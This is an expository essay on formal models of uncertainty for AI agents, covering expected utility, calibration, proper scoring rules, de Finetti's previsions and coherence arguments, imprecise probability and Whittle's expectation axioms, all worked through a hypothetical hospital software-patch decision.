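# Previsions, lower expectations and imprecise probability as ways to represent an AI agent's uncertainty

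## Probability, expectation and how forecasts are judged

Probability theory is the usual way to express uncertain beliefs as numbers. An agent, which may be a person, a company or a piece of software, gives every event a number between 0 and 1, weighs the possible results of each action by those numbers, and takes the action with the best average result. Imprecise probability is a family of alternatives that don't require an agent to give every event one exact number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) motivates them with the example of estimating the probability that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone might answer 0.75, but it is hard to see why that would be better than 0.7497 or 0.75001.

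For many purposes, a difference in the third or fourth decimal place is harmless. Problems arise when the evidence leaves open a much wider range of values and a choice depends on where in that range the number falls.

### The patch example

Suppose an AI system manages a hospital's network, and a supplier has released a software patch that nobody has tried there. The system can apply the patch at once, test it on a copy of the network first, or wait. The patch will work, have no effect, or do harm. The table gives the utility of each action in each case, on a scale where each extra unit counts as much as the one before.

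| Action | Works | No effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply now | 10 | 0 | −50 |
| Test on a copy | 6 | −1 | −5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the patch works, testing it first is worse than applying it immediately because the hospital stays exposed for longer, but testing cuts the loss from a harmful patch to a tenth.

These payoffs are invented, but hospitals do face this choice. ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, runs a programme called UPGRADE to build software that can find a weakness in a hospital's systems, obtain or write a patch automatically, test it in a model of the hospital and then deploy it. According to ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*, the agency initially committed up to $43 million to the research teams. One team, led by Northeastern University, aims to build "digital twins" of all of a hospital's devices so staff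 can see what a patch will do before they install it.

### From probabilities to a choice

Each row of the table is a gamble: an uncertain reward, written as a function from states of the world to numbers. To compare gambles, the standard agent needs a probability distribution over the states. For a finite set of states Ω, Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, gives three axioms:

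1. Every state ω has a probability p(ω) of at least 0.
2. The probability of an event, meaning a set of states, is the sum of the probabilities of the states in it.
3. The probability of Ω as a whole is 1.

Suppose the system gives probability 0.86 to "works", 0.08 to "no effect" and 0.06 to "harm". By the second axiom, its probability that the patch avoids harm is 0.94.

The expectation of a gamble f is its average payoff, with each state weighted by its probability:

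E(f) = Σ p(ω) f(ω), summed over all states ω.

Applying the patch then has an expectation of 0.86 × 10 + 0.08 × 0 − 0.06 × 50 = 5.6. The expectation is 0.86 × 6 − 0.08 × 1 − 0.06 × 5 = 4.78 for testing and 0 for waiting. The expectation of two gambles together is the sum of their separate expectations, and doubling a gamble doubles its expectation. A gamble worth 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise has an expectation equal to the event's probability. Someone who knows the expectation of every gamble therefore knows every probability, and either expectations or probabilities could serve as the starting point.

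An agent can use conditional probability to take account of evidence. The probability of A given B is P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above 0. If an inspection of the code rules out "no effect" and reveals nothing else, the probability that the patch works rises from 0.86 to 0.86 / 0.92, or about 0.935, and the probability of harm rises to about 0.065. The expected value of applying the patch is now 6.09, and that of testing is 5.28. An agent is called Bayesian if it learns this way, by replacing its old probabilities with conditional ones.

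Expected utility theory adds the rule that an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to it. Given the numbers above, the theory clearly requires the system to apply the patch without testing it.

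Some probabilities describe physical frequencies, like the share of sixes in many throws of a die. This patch can be applied to this network for the first time only once, so the 0.86 has to express a degree of belief. If the patch fails, that does not prove the number wrong, because a probability of 0.86 allows for failure.

### Checking many forecasts at once

A long run of forecasts provides more evidence about a forecaster than a single forecast does. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) describes calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30 percent of the days they give a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability they state.

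Forecasters' stated probabilities can differ widely from how often the events happen. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the meteorologist Brier sorted 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. When the forecast was 0.80 or higher, it rained only half the time. Machine-learning researchers run much the same check on their models, which *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes. They sort a model's answers into bins of similar confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps to get the expected calibration error.

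Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, as Dawid noted, but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones.

Brier also worried that a forecaster judged by a scoring formula may start "playing the system" and announce whatever forecast would score best. He proposed a penalty that removes this temptation. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score of a forecast p is now usually defined as (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the hospital system gives the patch a 0.86 chance of working and it works, the score is (0.86 − 1)² = 0.0196. If it does not work, the score is 0.7396.

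To see why honesty pays, suppose an agent believes that the probability is p but reports r. Its expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The report does not affect the first term, and the second is zero only when r equals p. With a belief of 0.86, the agent expects a score of 0.1204 if it reports honestly, 0.14 if it claims to be certain, and 0.25 if it reports 0.5. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty would be about 0.24 for an honest report of 0.86 and only 0.14 for a false claim of certainty, so the agent could lower its expected penalty by exaggerating.

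A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects to do best by reporting their true belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write S(P, Q) for the expected penalty on a forecast P when the outcome follows the distribution Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is −log p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and it penalises confident mistakes much more severely than the Brier score does. No forecast beats the true distribution in the long run under any proper rule, but the choice of rule still matters because two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders.

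A proper score also rewards more than calibration. Waghmare and Ziegel split the expected score into miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the forecasts separate the occasions on which the event happens from the rest), plus the uncertainty of the event itself. In a small example of Brier's, it rained on three of ten occasions. His original formula added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the figures here are half of his, to match the modern score. Forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21, all of it from uncertainty (0.3 × 0.7), with no miscalibration and no discrimination. The actual forecasts scored about 0.095. Because the constant forecast had no miscalibration to improve on, the actual forecasts must have beaten it through discrimination.

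Scoring rules can also be used for elicitation, which means getting an expert or a machine to state its beliefs in numbers. They can elicit an expectation without asking for the whole distribution. If an agent must name one number x for an uncertain quantity and is penalized by the squared distance between x and the result, it minimizes its expected penalty by naming the expectation. The hospital system would name 5.6 for the payoff of applying the patch. Waghmare and Ziegel note that a suitable penalty can also elicit quantiles, but that no penalty can elicit the variance on its own.

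AI systems already do well when scored on forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024, which the institute had to extrapolate. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within the noise and down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. So AI systems can produce good definite probabilities, at least for the kinds of question used in such contests, but these results don't show that a definite probability is the right summary of every state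 of evidence.

### When the evidence does not settle the numbers

The distribution (0.86, 0.08, 0.06) has to be based on evidence. Suppose the records of similar patches and the engineers' knowledge support only the claims that the patch works with probability at least 0.7 and does harm with probability between 0.02 and 0.20.

Many distributions fit that description. One is (0.80, 0.05, 0.15), under which applying is worth 0.5 and testing 4.0, so a standard agent would test. If w is the probability that the patch works and h is the probability of harm, applying beats testing by 1 + 3w − 46h, which is positive when h is below (1 + 3w) / 46. For the values of w consistent with the evidence, this threshold lies between about 0.067 and 0.082. The evidence is consistent with any h from 0.02 to 0.20, so the choice between a careful action and a reckless one depends on a number that nobody in the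 hospital can supply.

A defender of single distributions can reply that the system should average over what is unknown. If it spreads its belief evenly over all the distributions that fit the evidence, the average probability of harm is about 0.096, and testing comes out ahead, 4.23 to 3.23. This procedure is workable, but the result depends on the scale on which belief is spread evenly. For a small risk, it seems just as natural to spread belief evenly over the logarithm of the probability of harm, which treats the step from 2 to 4 percent like the step from 10 to 20. The average then drops to about 0.078, and testing leads by only 4.36 to 4.20, so the same evidence gives a margin of 0.16 instead of 1.00.

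Quaeghebeur makes a related point with two coins. One has landed heads once in two flips, the other a million times in two million. The natural estimate for the probability of heads is one half in both cases, but the second estimate is far more reliable. Standard probability can reflect this difference in how much an agent's estimate would change after another flip, though critics sometimes claim that it cannot tell much evidence from little. A Bayesian who starts with every bias of the coin equally likely, and has seen r heads in n flips, gives the next head a probability of (r + 1) / (n + 2), a formula that Dawid uses as an example. That is one half for both coins. After one more head, the probability rises to 0.6 for the first coin but by less than a millionth for the second. This calculation depends on the starting assumption about the biases, however, and the hospital system lacks good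 grounds for an assumption of that kind.

An agent might lack such grounds because of its situation or because of its own limits. The situation may be deeply uncertain, which Kwakkel, in *Managing deep uncertainty*, defines as one where the people involved in a decision do not know, or disagree about, how the system works, how likely its possible futures are and how much weight each outcome deserves. The agent may also be bounded, with limited computation and memory. It can then consider only so many hypotheses and may fail to reach a distribution that a more powerful reasoner would have found. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders and opponents of precise probability disagree about why agents lack exact beliefs. Defenders attribute this to limits of computation and introspection, while opponents hold that even an agent without those limits might, and perhaps should,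 have inexact beliefs when its evidence is poor.

The hospital system's beliefs can be described in three ways. The standard approach takes the probabilities of events as basic and calculates expectations from them. The second starts with gambles: Bruno de Finetti took as basic the price at which an agent would either buy or sell a gamble, and Peter Whittle took its expectation. On a finite set of states, a complete and consistent list of such prices contains the same information as a probability distribution, so applying the patch would still be worth 5.6 and testing it 4.78. The third approach, which Peter Walley worked out most fully, lets the buying price lie below the selling price, or equivalently represents belief by a set of distributions. An agent using this approach can represent "at least 0.7" and "between 0.02 and 0.20" without replacing them with exact probabilities. But its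 beliefs may not rank applying against testing, in which case it needs a further rule to choose between them.

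## De Finetti's previsions, 1931 to 1974

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, held that a probability is always some person's degree of belief and that nothing in the outside world corresponds to it. He put the sentence "Probability does not exist" at the head of his treatise *Theory of Probability*, published in Italian in 1970 and in English in 1974. According to Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, de Finetti had already written a complete account of this approach by April 1928 and began publishing it in 1930. Frank Ramsey had worked out a similar theory in Cambridge in 1926, but his paper appeared only in 1931, after his death. Neither man knew of the other's work at the time.

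Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, explains that de Finetti took expectation, which he called "prevision", as the basic notion and derived probability from it, reversing the usual order. An event is treated as a quantity worth 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and its probability is the prevision of that quantity. The same rules therefore apply to events, such as "the patch works", and to other quantities, such as the payoff from applying the patch.

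Starting with expectations instead of probabilities also saves an agent some work. An engineer may have a fair idea of how many hours of downtime a patch will cause on average, without having a probability for one hour, for two hours and so on. If expectations are derived from probabilities, the engineer needs all of those probabilities first. De Finetti let the engineer state the average directly. A prevision is a valuation and need not be a possible result. For example, the prevision of one throw of a fair die is 3.5.

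### The two-sided price

De Finetti gave two definitions of prevision. In the first, an agent's prevision for an uncertain quantity X is the price μ it names, after which an opponent chooses a number c and the agent receives c(X − μ). If c is positive, the agent has bought c units of X at μ each, and if c is negative, it has sold |c| units at that price. Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, gives the example of someone whose degree of belief in a proposition is 0.7. That person must be willing both to buy and to sell, for 70 cents, a contract that pays one euro if the proposition is true.

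The opponent chooses the sign of c after hearing the price, so the agent has one less obvious reason to misreport it. Gillies compares the agent to a share dealer, who will quote a low price if he knows the customer wants to sell and a high price if he knows the customer wants to buy. A dealer who doesn't know which the customer wants has to quote what the share seems to be worth.

An agent's prices are coherent if no finite combination of bets at those prices loses money in every state. Suppose the hospital's system sets a price of 0.8 on a ticket that pays 1 if the patch works, and 0.3 on a ticket that pays 1 if it does harm. An opponent sells the system one of each for 1.1. If the patch can't both work and do harm, the tickets pay at most 1, so the system loses at least 0.1 in every state and its prices are incoherent.

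| The system's gain | Works | No effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Works" ticket, bought for 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| "Harm" ticket, bought for 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| Both together | −0.10 | −1.10 | −0.10 |

The system loses at least 0.10 for certain. The opponent needs no knowledge of patches to arrange this, only the two prices.

The same trick proves the general rule. Let A and B be events that cannot both happen, with prices a and b, and let c be the price of a ticket on "A or B". That ticket pays exactly what the other two pay together. If a + b is greater than c, the opponent sells the agent the separate tickets and buys the joint one. The payoffs cancel, so the agent loses a + b − c. If a + b is less than c, the opponent makes the opposite trades. The agent avoids a sure loss only if c = a + b, which is the addition rule for probabilities. Similar trades show that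 a ticket on an event that is certain to happen must cost 1, that no ticket may have a negative price, and that the prevision of a sum of two quantities must equal the sum of their previsions.

Conversely, if all the prices are expectations under one probability distribution, every bet has an expected gain of zero under it. So does every combination of bets, and therefore no combination can lose in every state. It is harder to show that if an agent avoids sure loss, its prices are always expectations under some distribution. Nau proves a general version of this in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, using a variant of Farkas's lemma, a result about when a set of linear inequalities has a solution.

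The same mathematics appears in finance, where a sure gain for one trader is called arbitrage. A market without arbitrage has a set of "state prices", each the price today of a claim that pays one unit of money in one state. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) treats de Finetti's theorem and the fundamental theorem of asset pricing as a single result that can be read as a statement about belief or about prices. Maggis (2023), in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*, credits de Finetti's 1931 paper on the subjective meaning of probability with laying the foundations of arbitrage theory.

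### The quadratic penalty

In the second definition, which involves no opponent, the agent names a number x as its forecast of the quantity X and later incurs a penalty of (X − x)². The total penalty is the sum over all the quantities forecast. A set of forecasts is coherent if no other set would give a smaller total penalty in every state.

Suppose an agent gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 if the event happens and 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 if it doesn't. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5 would have given a penalty of 0.50 either way, so the agent's penalty is certain to be 0.02 higher.

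The reason is easy to see if each pair of forecasts is drawn as a point in the plane. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. The coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between the outcomes. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving a forecast from any point off that line to the nearest point on it brings it closer to both outcomes.

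The hospital system's prices of 0.8 and 0.3 also fail this test. Forecasts of 0.75 for "works" and 0.25 for "harm" would have lowered its penalty from 0.13 to 0.125 if the patch works, from 0.73 to 0.625 if it has no effect, and from 1.13 to 1.125 if it does harm. As Wheeler notes, the two definitions always agree on which previsions are coherent.

The result depends on the choice of penalty. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the incoherent forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 would do no worse than the coherent forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5, because both pairs would receive a total penalty of exactly 1 whatever happened. Someone who uses the second definition to argue that beliefs must obey the laws of probability therefore also has to defend the quadratic penalty, or at least the wider class of strictly proper scoring rules that includes it.

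### Called-off bets and repeated events

De Finetti represented conditional beliefs with bets that can be called off. An agent's prevision of X given an event B is the price at which it would trade X if the trade were to be cancelled, and any money returned, whenever B does not happen. Coherence requires that this prevision, multiplied by the probability of B, equal the prevision of a gamble that pays X if B happens and 0 otherwise.

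The system gives 0.86 to "works" and 0.92 to "some effect", meaning that the patch either works or does harm. Its price for a ticket on "works" that is called off, with the price refunded, if there is no effect must then be 0.86 / 0.92, or about 0.935. If it names 0.90 instead, an opponent can sell it an ordinary ticket on "works" for 0.86, buy nine tenths of a ticket on "some effect" from it for 0.828, and buy the called-off ticket from it for 0.90. The system takes in a net 0.868 at the start and pays out a net 0.90 in all three states, so it always loses 0.032.

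The agent makes all these bets before learning whether B is true, so the argument shows only how its present prices must fit together. It takes a further argument to show that the agent must still use the called-off price after learning B. Under this definition, the agent can name a called-off price even when it gives B probability 0, whereas the usual ratio would require dividing by zero.

De Finetti also had to explain how someone who denies the existence of objective probabilities can learn from repeated trials. A statistician would normally say that each patch from a supplier has the same unknown chance θ of working and that the record of past patches helps to estimate it. De Finetti replaced the unknown chance with a symmetry in the agent's own beliefs. Beliefs about a series of trials are exchangeable if the probability of a sequence depends only on how many successes it contains and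 not on their order. De Finetti proved that if the series could go on without limit, the probability of any particular sequence with h successes and t failures is

∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ μ(dθ),

for exactly one distribution μ over the numbers from 0 to 1. The agent's beliefs have the same form as those of someone who is unsure of a fixed chance θ and has the beliefs μ about it. Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's Gambit*, sketches a proof that treats the trials as draws from an urn without replacement. As the urn grows, taking a ball out makes less and less difference to what remains, and the draws come to look like independent trials. If μ is spread evenly, the agent's probability of success after r successes in n trials is (r + 1) / (n + 2), the formula from the two-coin example.

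So an agent can learn from frequencies without believing in chances. But its judgement that the order of the observations doesn't matter is subjective, and two people may see different symmetries. Schwarz imagines two scientists who have made the same observations, yet one puts the half-life of radium-227 at 42 seconds and the other at 42 years. He finds it hard to accept that neither is objectively wrong, and suggests adding a standard for correct starting beliefs, which de Finetti did not want.

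### Infinitely many states

The standard axioms, published by Andrei Kolmogorov in 1933, include countable additivity. This means that if no two events in an infinite sequence can both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. De Finetti refused to require this. His betting argument uses finite combinations of bets, so it supports additivity only for finitely many events. He also thought an agent should be free to regard every whole number as equally likely to win a lottery. Countable additivity rules this out, because infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either 0 or infinity. Finite additivity lets each number have probability 0 while the whole set has probability 1.

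That freedom has drawbacks. An agent with these beliefs would give away a ticket on any single number. If it gave away all of them, it would have to pay 1 for certain, and it avoids sure loss only because the rules allow only finitely many bets. The limit of a sequence of previsions can also differ from the prevision of the limit. A gamble that pays 1 if the winning number is above n has a prevision of 1 for every n, even though its payoff for any particular winning number drops to 0 once n is large enough. If two such lotteries are independent, then given the winning number in either one, the agent is certain that the winning number in the other is larger.

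Much of ordinary probability theory relies on exchanging limits and expectations, and without countable additivity many of its theorems need extra conditions. Peter Whittle, who also started from expectation, added a continuity axiom to rule out such cases. The dispute doesn't affect the patch example because it has only three states.

### What a few prices imply about the rest

De Finetti's fundamental theorem of prevision concerns an agent that has priced some quantities but not others. If its stated previsions are coherent, the previsions it could add for any further quantity without exposing itself to sure loss form a closed interval. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives the version for events. If the new event is a linear combination of those already priced, its probability is fixed. Otherwise, the agent may coherently choose any value in the interval.

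Suppose the hospital's system has only one price, 0.8 for "works". The remaining 0.2 is divided between "no effect" and "harm". If h is the probability of harm, the prevision of applying the patch is 0.8 × 10 − 50h = 8 − 50h. Since h can be anything from 0 to 0.2, this prevision ranges from −2 to 8. The prevision of testing is 4.6 − 4h, which ranges only from 3.8 to 4.6.

An agent that prices the gamble outside the interval can also be made to lose in every state. Suppose the system makes a fixed payment of 2 and buys 60 tickets on "works" at 0.8 each. This package pays −2 + 60 × 0.2 = 10 if the patch works and −2 − 60 × 0.8 = −50 if it doesn't. Applying the patch is at least as good as the package in every state, and the package has a prevision of −2, so the prevision of applying can't be lower. If the system priced applying at −3, an opponent could take over the gamble in return for a payment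 of 3, sell the system the 60 tickets, and leave it with a loss of at least 1 in every state. A package of 10 tickets and a fixed payment of 8 to the system gives the upper limit in the same way.

Lad, Dickey and Rahman (1990), in *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, recast the theorem as a pair of linear programmes, optimisation problems that standard software can solve. For a gamble f, one programme finds the smallest value of Σ p(ω)f(ω) and the other finds the largest, over all probability distributions p that agree with the stated prices. They also let an agent start from bounds on previsions or orderings of them instead of exact values. *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms* (2020) states the theorem for bounded conditional quantities, which covers called-off bets, and the coherent values again form a closed interval.

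One more prevision can narrow the interval to a single value. Suppose the engineers have tested many patches and can value "test on a copy" directly at 4.2, although they have no figure for the risk of harm. Together with 0.8 for "works", this implies that 4.6 − 4h = 4.2, so h, the probability of harm, is 0.1. Applying the patch is then worth exactly 3, which is less than 4.2, so the system should test. The engineers didn't have to judge the probability of harm directly, because they could derive it from the value of a more familiar gamble.

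De Finetti's approach suits a bounded agent. A list of 30 yes-or-no questions can have more than a billion combinations of answers, and an agent that begins with a full distribution needs a probability for each of them. Under de Finetti's approach, the agent can assign previsions to the few quantities it knows something about and work out bounds for others when a decision requires them. It can start with any collection of quantities. *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations* (2013) points out that the collection need not include sums of its members, whereas the domain of an ordinary expectation does. An agent that discovers its previsions are incoherent can also revise them, and Nau describes linear programming methods for finding and reconciling the inconsistencies.

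A programme with one unknown for every combination of answers soon becomes too large to write out as questions are added. Checking a list of probabilities for coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. An agent with limited computing power will sometimes have to settle for bounds wider than the best ones, or for prices it has not fully checked.

The theorem also doesn't tell the agent what to do. With the single price of 0.8, the difference between applying and testing is 3.4 − 46h, which ranges from −5.8 to 3.4, so either could be better. De Finetti expected the agent to think further and settle on a number, but *Constriction for sets of probabilities* observes that he gave no specific method for choosing one. In *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011) report that he and the statistician Leonard Savage thought an interval of probabilities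 describes incomplete knowledge of an exact opinion, rather than a kind of belief in its own right. They compared it to knowing only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle, which is enough to put bounds on its area, though the area itself is exact. Walley later made such intervals the basis of his theory.

### Objections to the betting argument

The betting argument assumes that twice the payoff is worth twice as much, which is seldom true of money. Someone with £500 in savings, whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth, would pay only about £191 for what they consider an even chance of winning £500. Their betting price then reflects caution as well as belief. Ramsey therefore measured the stakes in utility. De Finetti's early papers used money, and Gillies prefers this because he doubts that anyone can construct a satisfactory scale of utility. He recommends stakes that are small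 compared with the bettor's wealth. The same person would pay almost exactly 50 pence for an even chance of winning £1. Ramsey had complained that people can't be bothered with trifling bets, but Gillies thinks a cooperative subject and a sensible stake would overcome this problem. De Finetti had his students post odds on Italian football matches.

A more serious difficulty is that the opponent may know more than the agent does. If the supplier has already seen the patch fail elsewhere, it will be eager to sell the hospital's system tickets on "works" at 0.8, and that eagerness is evidence that the price is too high. A sensible agent would protect itself by buying only at a low price and selling only at a high one, or would refuse to trade. Gillies admits that real share dealers quote separate prices for buying and selling. Berkovitz reports that de Finetti came to see that facing an opponent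 turns the exercise into a game, in which an agent may have reason to misstate its opinion, and that he preferred the quadratic penalty in his later work for this reason. The change seems to answer the objection, since the penalty involves no opponent who could use private information to choose which side of a bet to take.

One objection to de Finetti's theory is that it obliges an agent to take either side of any bet. Vicig and Seidenfeld note that de Finetti and Savage conceded in 1962 that nobody is willing to accept all the bets the theory demands, but replied that the scheme describes an idealised agent who has thought each question through. Berkovitz defends a similar reading, on which bets measure opinions that already exist, as a voltmeter measures a battery's voltage, and do not define what an opinion is. On this reading, the betting scheme can be useful even if it is artificial.

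Yet the argument depends on requiring the agent to quote a single price. As Wheeler explains, an agent can also avoid sure loss with a buying price below its selling price. The evidence about the patch supports a probability of at least 0.7 that it works and at least 0.02 that it does harm. A system that would buy the "works" ticket for up to 0.70 and sell it for 0.98 or more avoids sure loss without having a single probability for "works". Avoiding sure loss requires an agent's two-sided prices to be additive if it has them for everything, but doesn't require it to have them.

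De Finetti and Savage tried to show that declining to trade has a cost. Vicig and Seidenfeld retell their example in euros. An agent can buy any of 100 tickets, priced from €1 to €100 in steps of €1, that each pay €100 if an event happens. It can also buy any of another 100, at the same prices, that each pay €100 if the event doesn't happen. An agent that gives the event a probability of 0.63 buys 63 tickets on it and 37 against it, and gains €3,581 if it happens and €981 if it doesn't. An agent that gives a range of probabilities from 0.53 to 0.73 buys only the tickets that are clearly worth their price, 53 on the event and 27 against it. It gains €3,491 or €891, which is €90 less in either case.

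Vicig and Seidenfeld reject this account of how the second agent would choose, and the arithmetic supports them. On that account, the agent declines ten tickets on the event, priced from €54 to €63, and ten against it, priced from €28 to €37. The twenty tickets cost €910 in total and pay €1,000 whatever happens. An agent that considers them in combination will see a certain gain of €90 and buy them all, without needing an exact probability, so the example is a reason not to judge bets one at a time.

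De Finetti had an older and more practical defence of exact probabilities. In 1931 he compared them to the exact lengths and weights that scientists use in calculations, although every real measurement is approximate. He also thought that ranges soon become too wide to be useful. If a doctor will come with a probability between 0.80 and 0.95, and will cure the patient on arrival with a probability between 0.25 and 0.40, the chance of a cure is between 0.20 and 0.38, which he considered little more informative than the words "fairly doubtful". But the range is wide because so little is known about the doctor, and picking exact inputs would hide that without adding any knowledge. Treating the probabilities as exact is harmless when every number in the range leads to the same action, but not for the patch, because the choice between applying and testing changes within the range.

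De Finetti openly accepted a last restriction, that bets and penalties need an outcome someone can check. He assigned probabilities only to events that are verifiable in at least a broad sense. A bet that the patch will do harm within 30 days can be settled, but a bet that it will never do harm can only be lost. Gillies makes the same point about universal scientific laws and concludes that betting can measure many beliefs but not all.

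### Calibration and honest reports

Coherence requires an agent's prices to be consistent with one another, but it doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. A system that prices "works" at 0.99 for each of a hundred patches, and treats them as independent, is still coherent if sixty of them fail. In 1982 Dawid proved that a coherent agent must expect its own forecasts to be well calibrated, but that expectation can be wrong.

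Critics have often objected to this. Berkovitz quotes the philosopher Alan Hájek's complaint that the theory permits states of belief "that we would normally call crazy", and replies that coherence was only one of de Finetti's demands, since he also expected probabilities to come from rigorous inductive reasoning based on all the available information. For example, an agent that treats the patches as exchangeable, and whose distribution μ rules out no value of θ, will lower its price as the failures accumulate. The agent that stays at 0.99 has in effect put all of μ on a single value. Coherence allows this, so anyone who wants calibrated forecasts from a coherent system has to rely on its data and assumptions, and then check the results.

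Like squared-error scoring, the quadratic penalty rewards an honest report of an expectation, but only if the hospital's system has no other interest in what the hospital does with its answer. The penalty also produces a single number whatever the state of the agent's evidence. If the system reports that applying is worth 3, the hospital's staff cannot tell from the number alone whether it follows from a well-supported value of 4.2 for testing or is a midpoint the system picked between −2 and 8.

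## Whittle's expectation-first probability, from 1970

De Finetti treated an expectation as the price at which a particular person would trade. Peter Whittle, a New Zealand mathematician who held a chair at Cambridge from 1967, also took expectation as basic, but used it to set out ordinary probability theory. His textbook, *Probability via Expectation*, came out in 1970 and reached a fourth edition in 2000.

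### The axioms

Whittle begins with a set of possible states and attaches a number E(X), the expectation, to every numerical quantity X that someone could observe. These numbers have to satisfy four axioms:

1. Positivity: if X is never negative, E(X) is not negative.
2. Linearity: E(aX + bY) = aE(X) + bE(Y) for any constants a and b.
3. Normalisation: E(1) = 1.
4. Continuity: if the quantities X₁, X₂, … decrease to 0 in every state, their expectations also decrease to 0.

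Linearity rules out reading an expectation as the most likely value. The statistician Jonathan Rougier gives an example in *Expectation and statistical inference*. A man leaves £1 million to one of his seven children, chosen by the day of the week on which he dies. The most likely amount for each child is nothing, but together they are certain to receive £1 million, so the seven expectations must add up to £1 million. The axioms allow expecting a seventh of the money for each child or all of it for the eldest, because they require only that the expectations be consistent with one another.

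Like de Finetti, Whittle defines an event's probability as the expectation of a quantity worth 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The probability can't be negative, by positivity. It can't exceed 1, because one minus the quantity is also never negative. If two events can't both happen, the quantity for "A or B" is the sum of the quantities for A and B, so linearity gives the addition rule. Rougier (2016) proves in *Probability* that no other way of defining probability from expectation would satisfy the usual laws.

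The continuity axiom extends the addition rule to infinitely many events. Suppose no two of the events A₁, A₂, … can both happen, and let Rₙ equal 1 if one of the events after the nth happens and 0 otherwise. At most one event happens in any state, so Rₙ is 0 there once n is large enough. Rₙ therefore decreases to 0 in every state, and by the axiom its expectation does too. E(Rₙ) is the probability that any of the events happens, minus the sum of the first n probabilities, so the infinite sum must equal the probability that any of them happens. This is countable additivity, and it rules out de Finetti's lottery over the whole numbers.

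### Averages and prices

According to the bookseller Ex Libris's contents list, Whittle's first chapter covers averages over a finite population and repeated sampling, and the axioms come in the second. On this reading, an expectation is an idealised average over many repetitions. Suppose the hospital's supplier has records of 200 comparable patches, of which 172 worked, 16 had no effect and 12 did harm. Applying all 200 would have earned 172 × 10 − 12 × 50 = 1,120, or 5.6 per patch. De Finetti's agent might also name 5.6, but as a price, and it could do so without any records.

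Under Whittle's reading, other people can check the number. *Foundations of quantum physics II. The thermal interpretation* (Neumaier, 2019) sets out the theory in Whittle's manner and judges a model by how well its expectations match sample averages. For a one-off event like the hospital's patch, someone has to decide which cases count as repetitions, and an average over other suppliers' patches might be very different. Sampling therefore doesn't remove the personal judgement that de Finetti put at the centre of his theory.

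Sampling also gives the continuity axiom less support than it first appears to. The average over any finite sample obeys all four axioms, but a limit of such averages may break the fourth, continuity. Among the whole numbers from 1 to N, the share above 100 is (N − 100) / N, which approaches 1 as N grows, and the same happens with any other threshold. In the limit, these averages behave like de Finetti's lottery. This example contradicts Neumaier, who counts limits of samples among the models that satisfy the axioms. Whittle therefore has to assume continuity separately, and the best reason to do so is that it lets mathematicians exchange limits and expectations. Rougier doubts that the choice matters at the level of his lectures, and prefers finite additivity for reasoning about the real world.

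### The same theory in a different order

On a finite set of states, continuity follows from the other three axioms. Halpern and Pucella (2014), in *Reasoning about Expectation*, describe how probability measures and expectation operators correspond one to one. With infinitely many states, all four axioms together are equivalent to Kolmogorov's theory, as Harremoës (2024) also observes in *Probability via Expectation Measures*, provided that the agent has expectations for enough quantities to cover the events in question. The hospital therefore can't get a new answer from Whittle's system.

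Starting with expectation changes the order in which probability theory is developed. A standard advanced textbook defines a space of events, then a probability measure on it, then uncertain quantities as functions on that space, and finally their expectations. Rougier (2013), in *APTS lecture notes on Statistical Inference*, objects that a statistician naturally starts with the uncertain quantities and people's judgements about them. He considers expectation a better primitive because he often has beliefs about a collection of quantities that "do not involve probabilities" but do obey the axioms of expectation. For example, he guesses that sea level will rise by 80 cm by 2100, based on scattered beliefs about ice sheets, simulations and the people who work on them.

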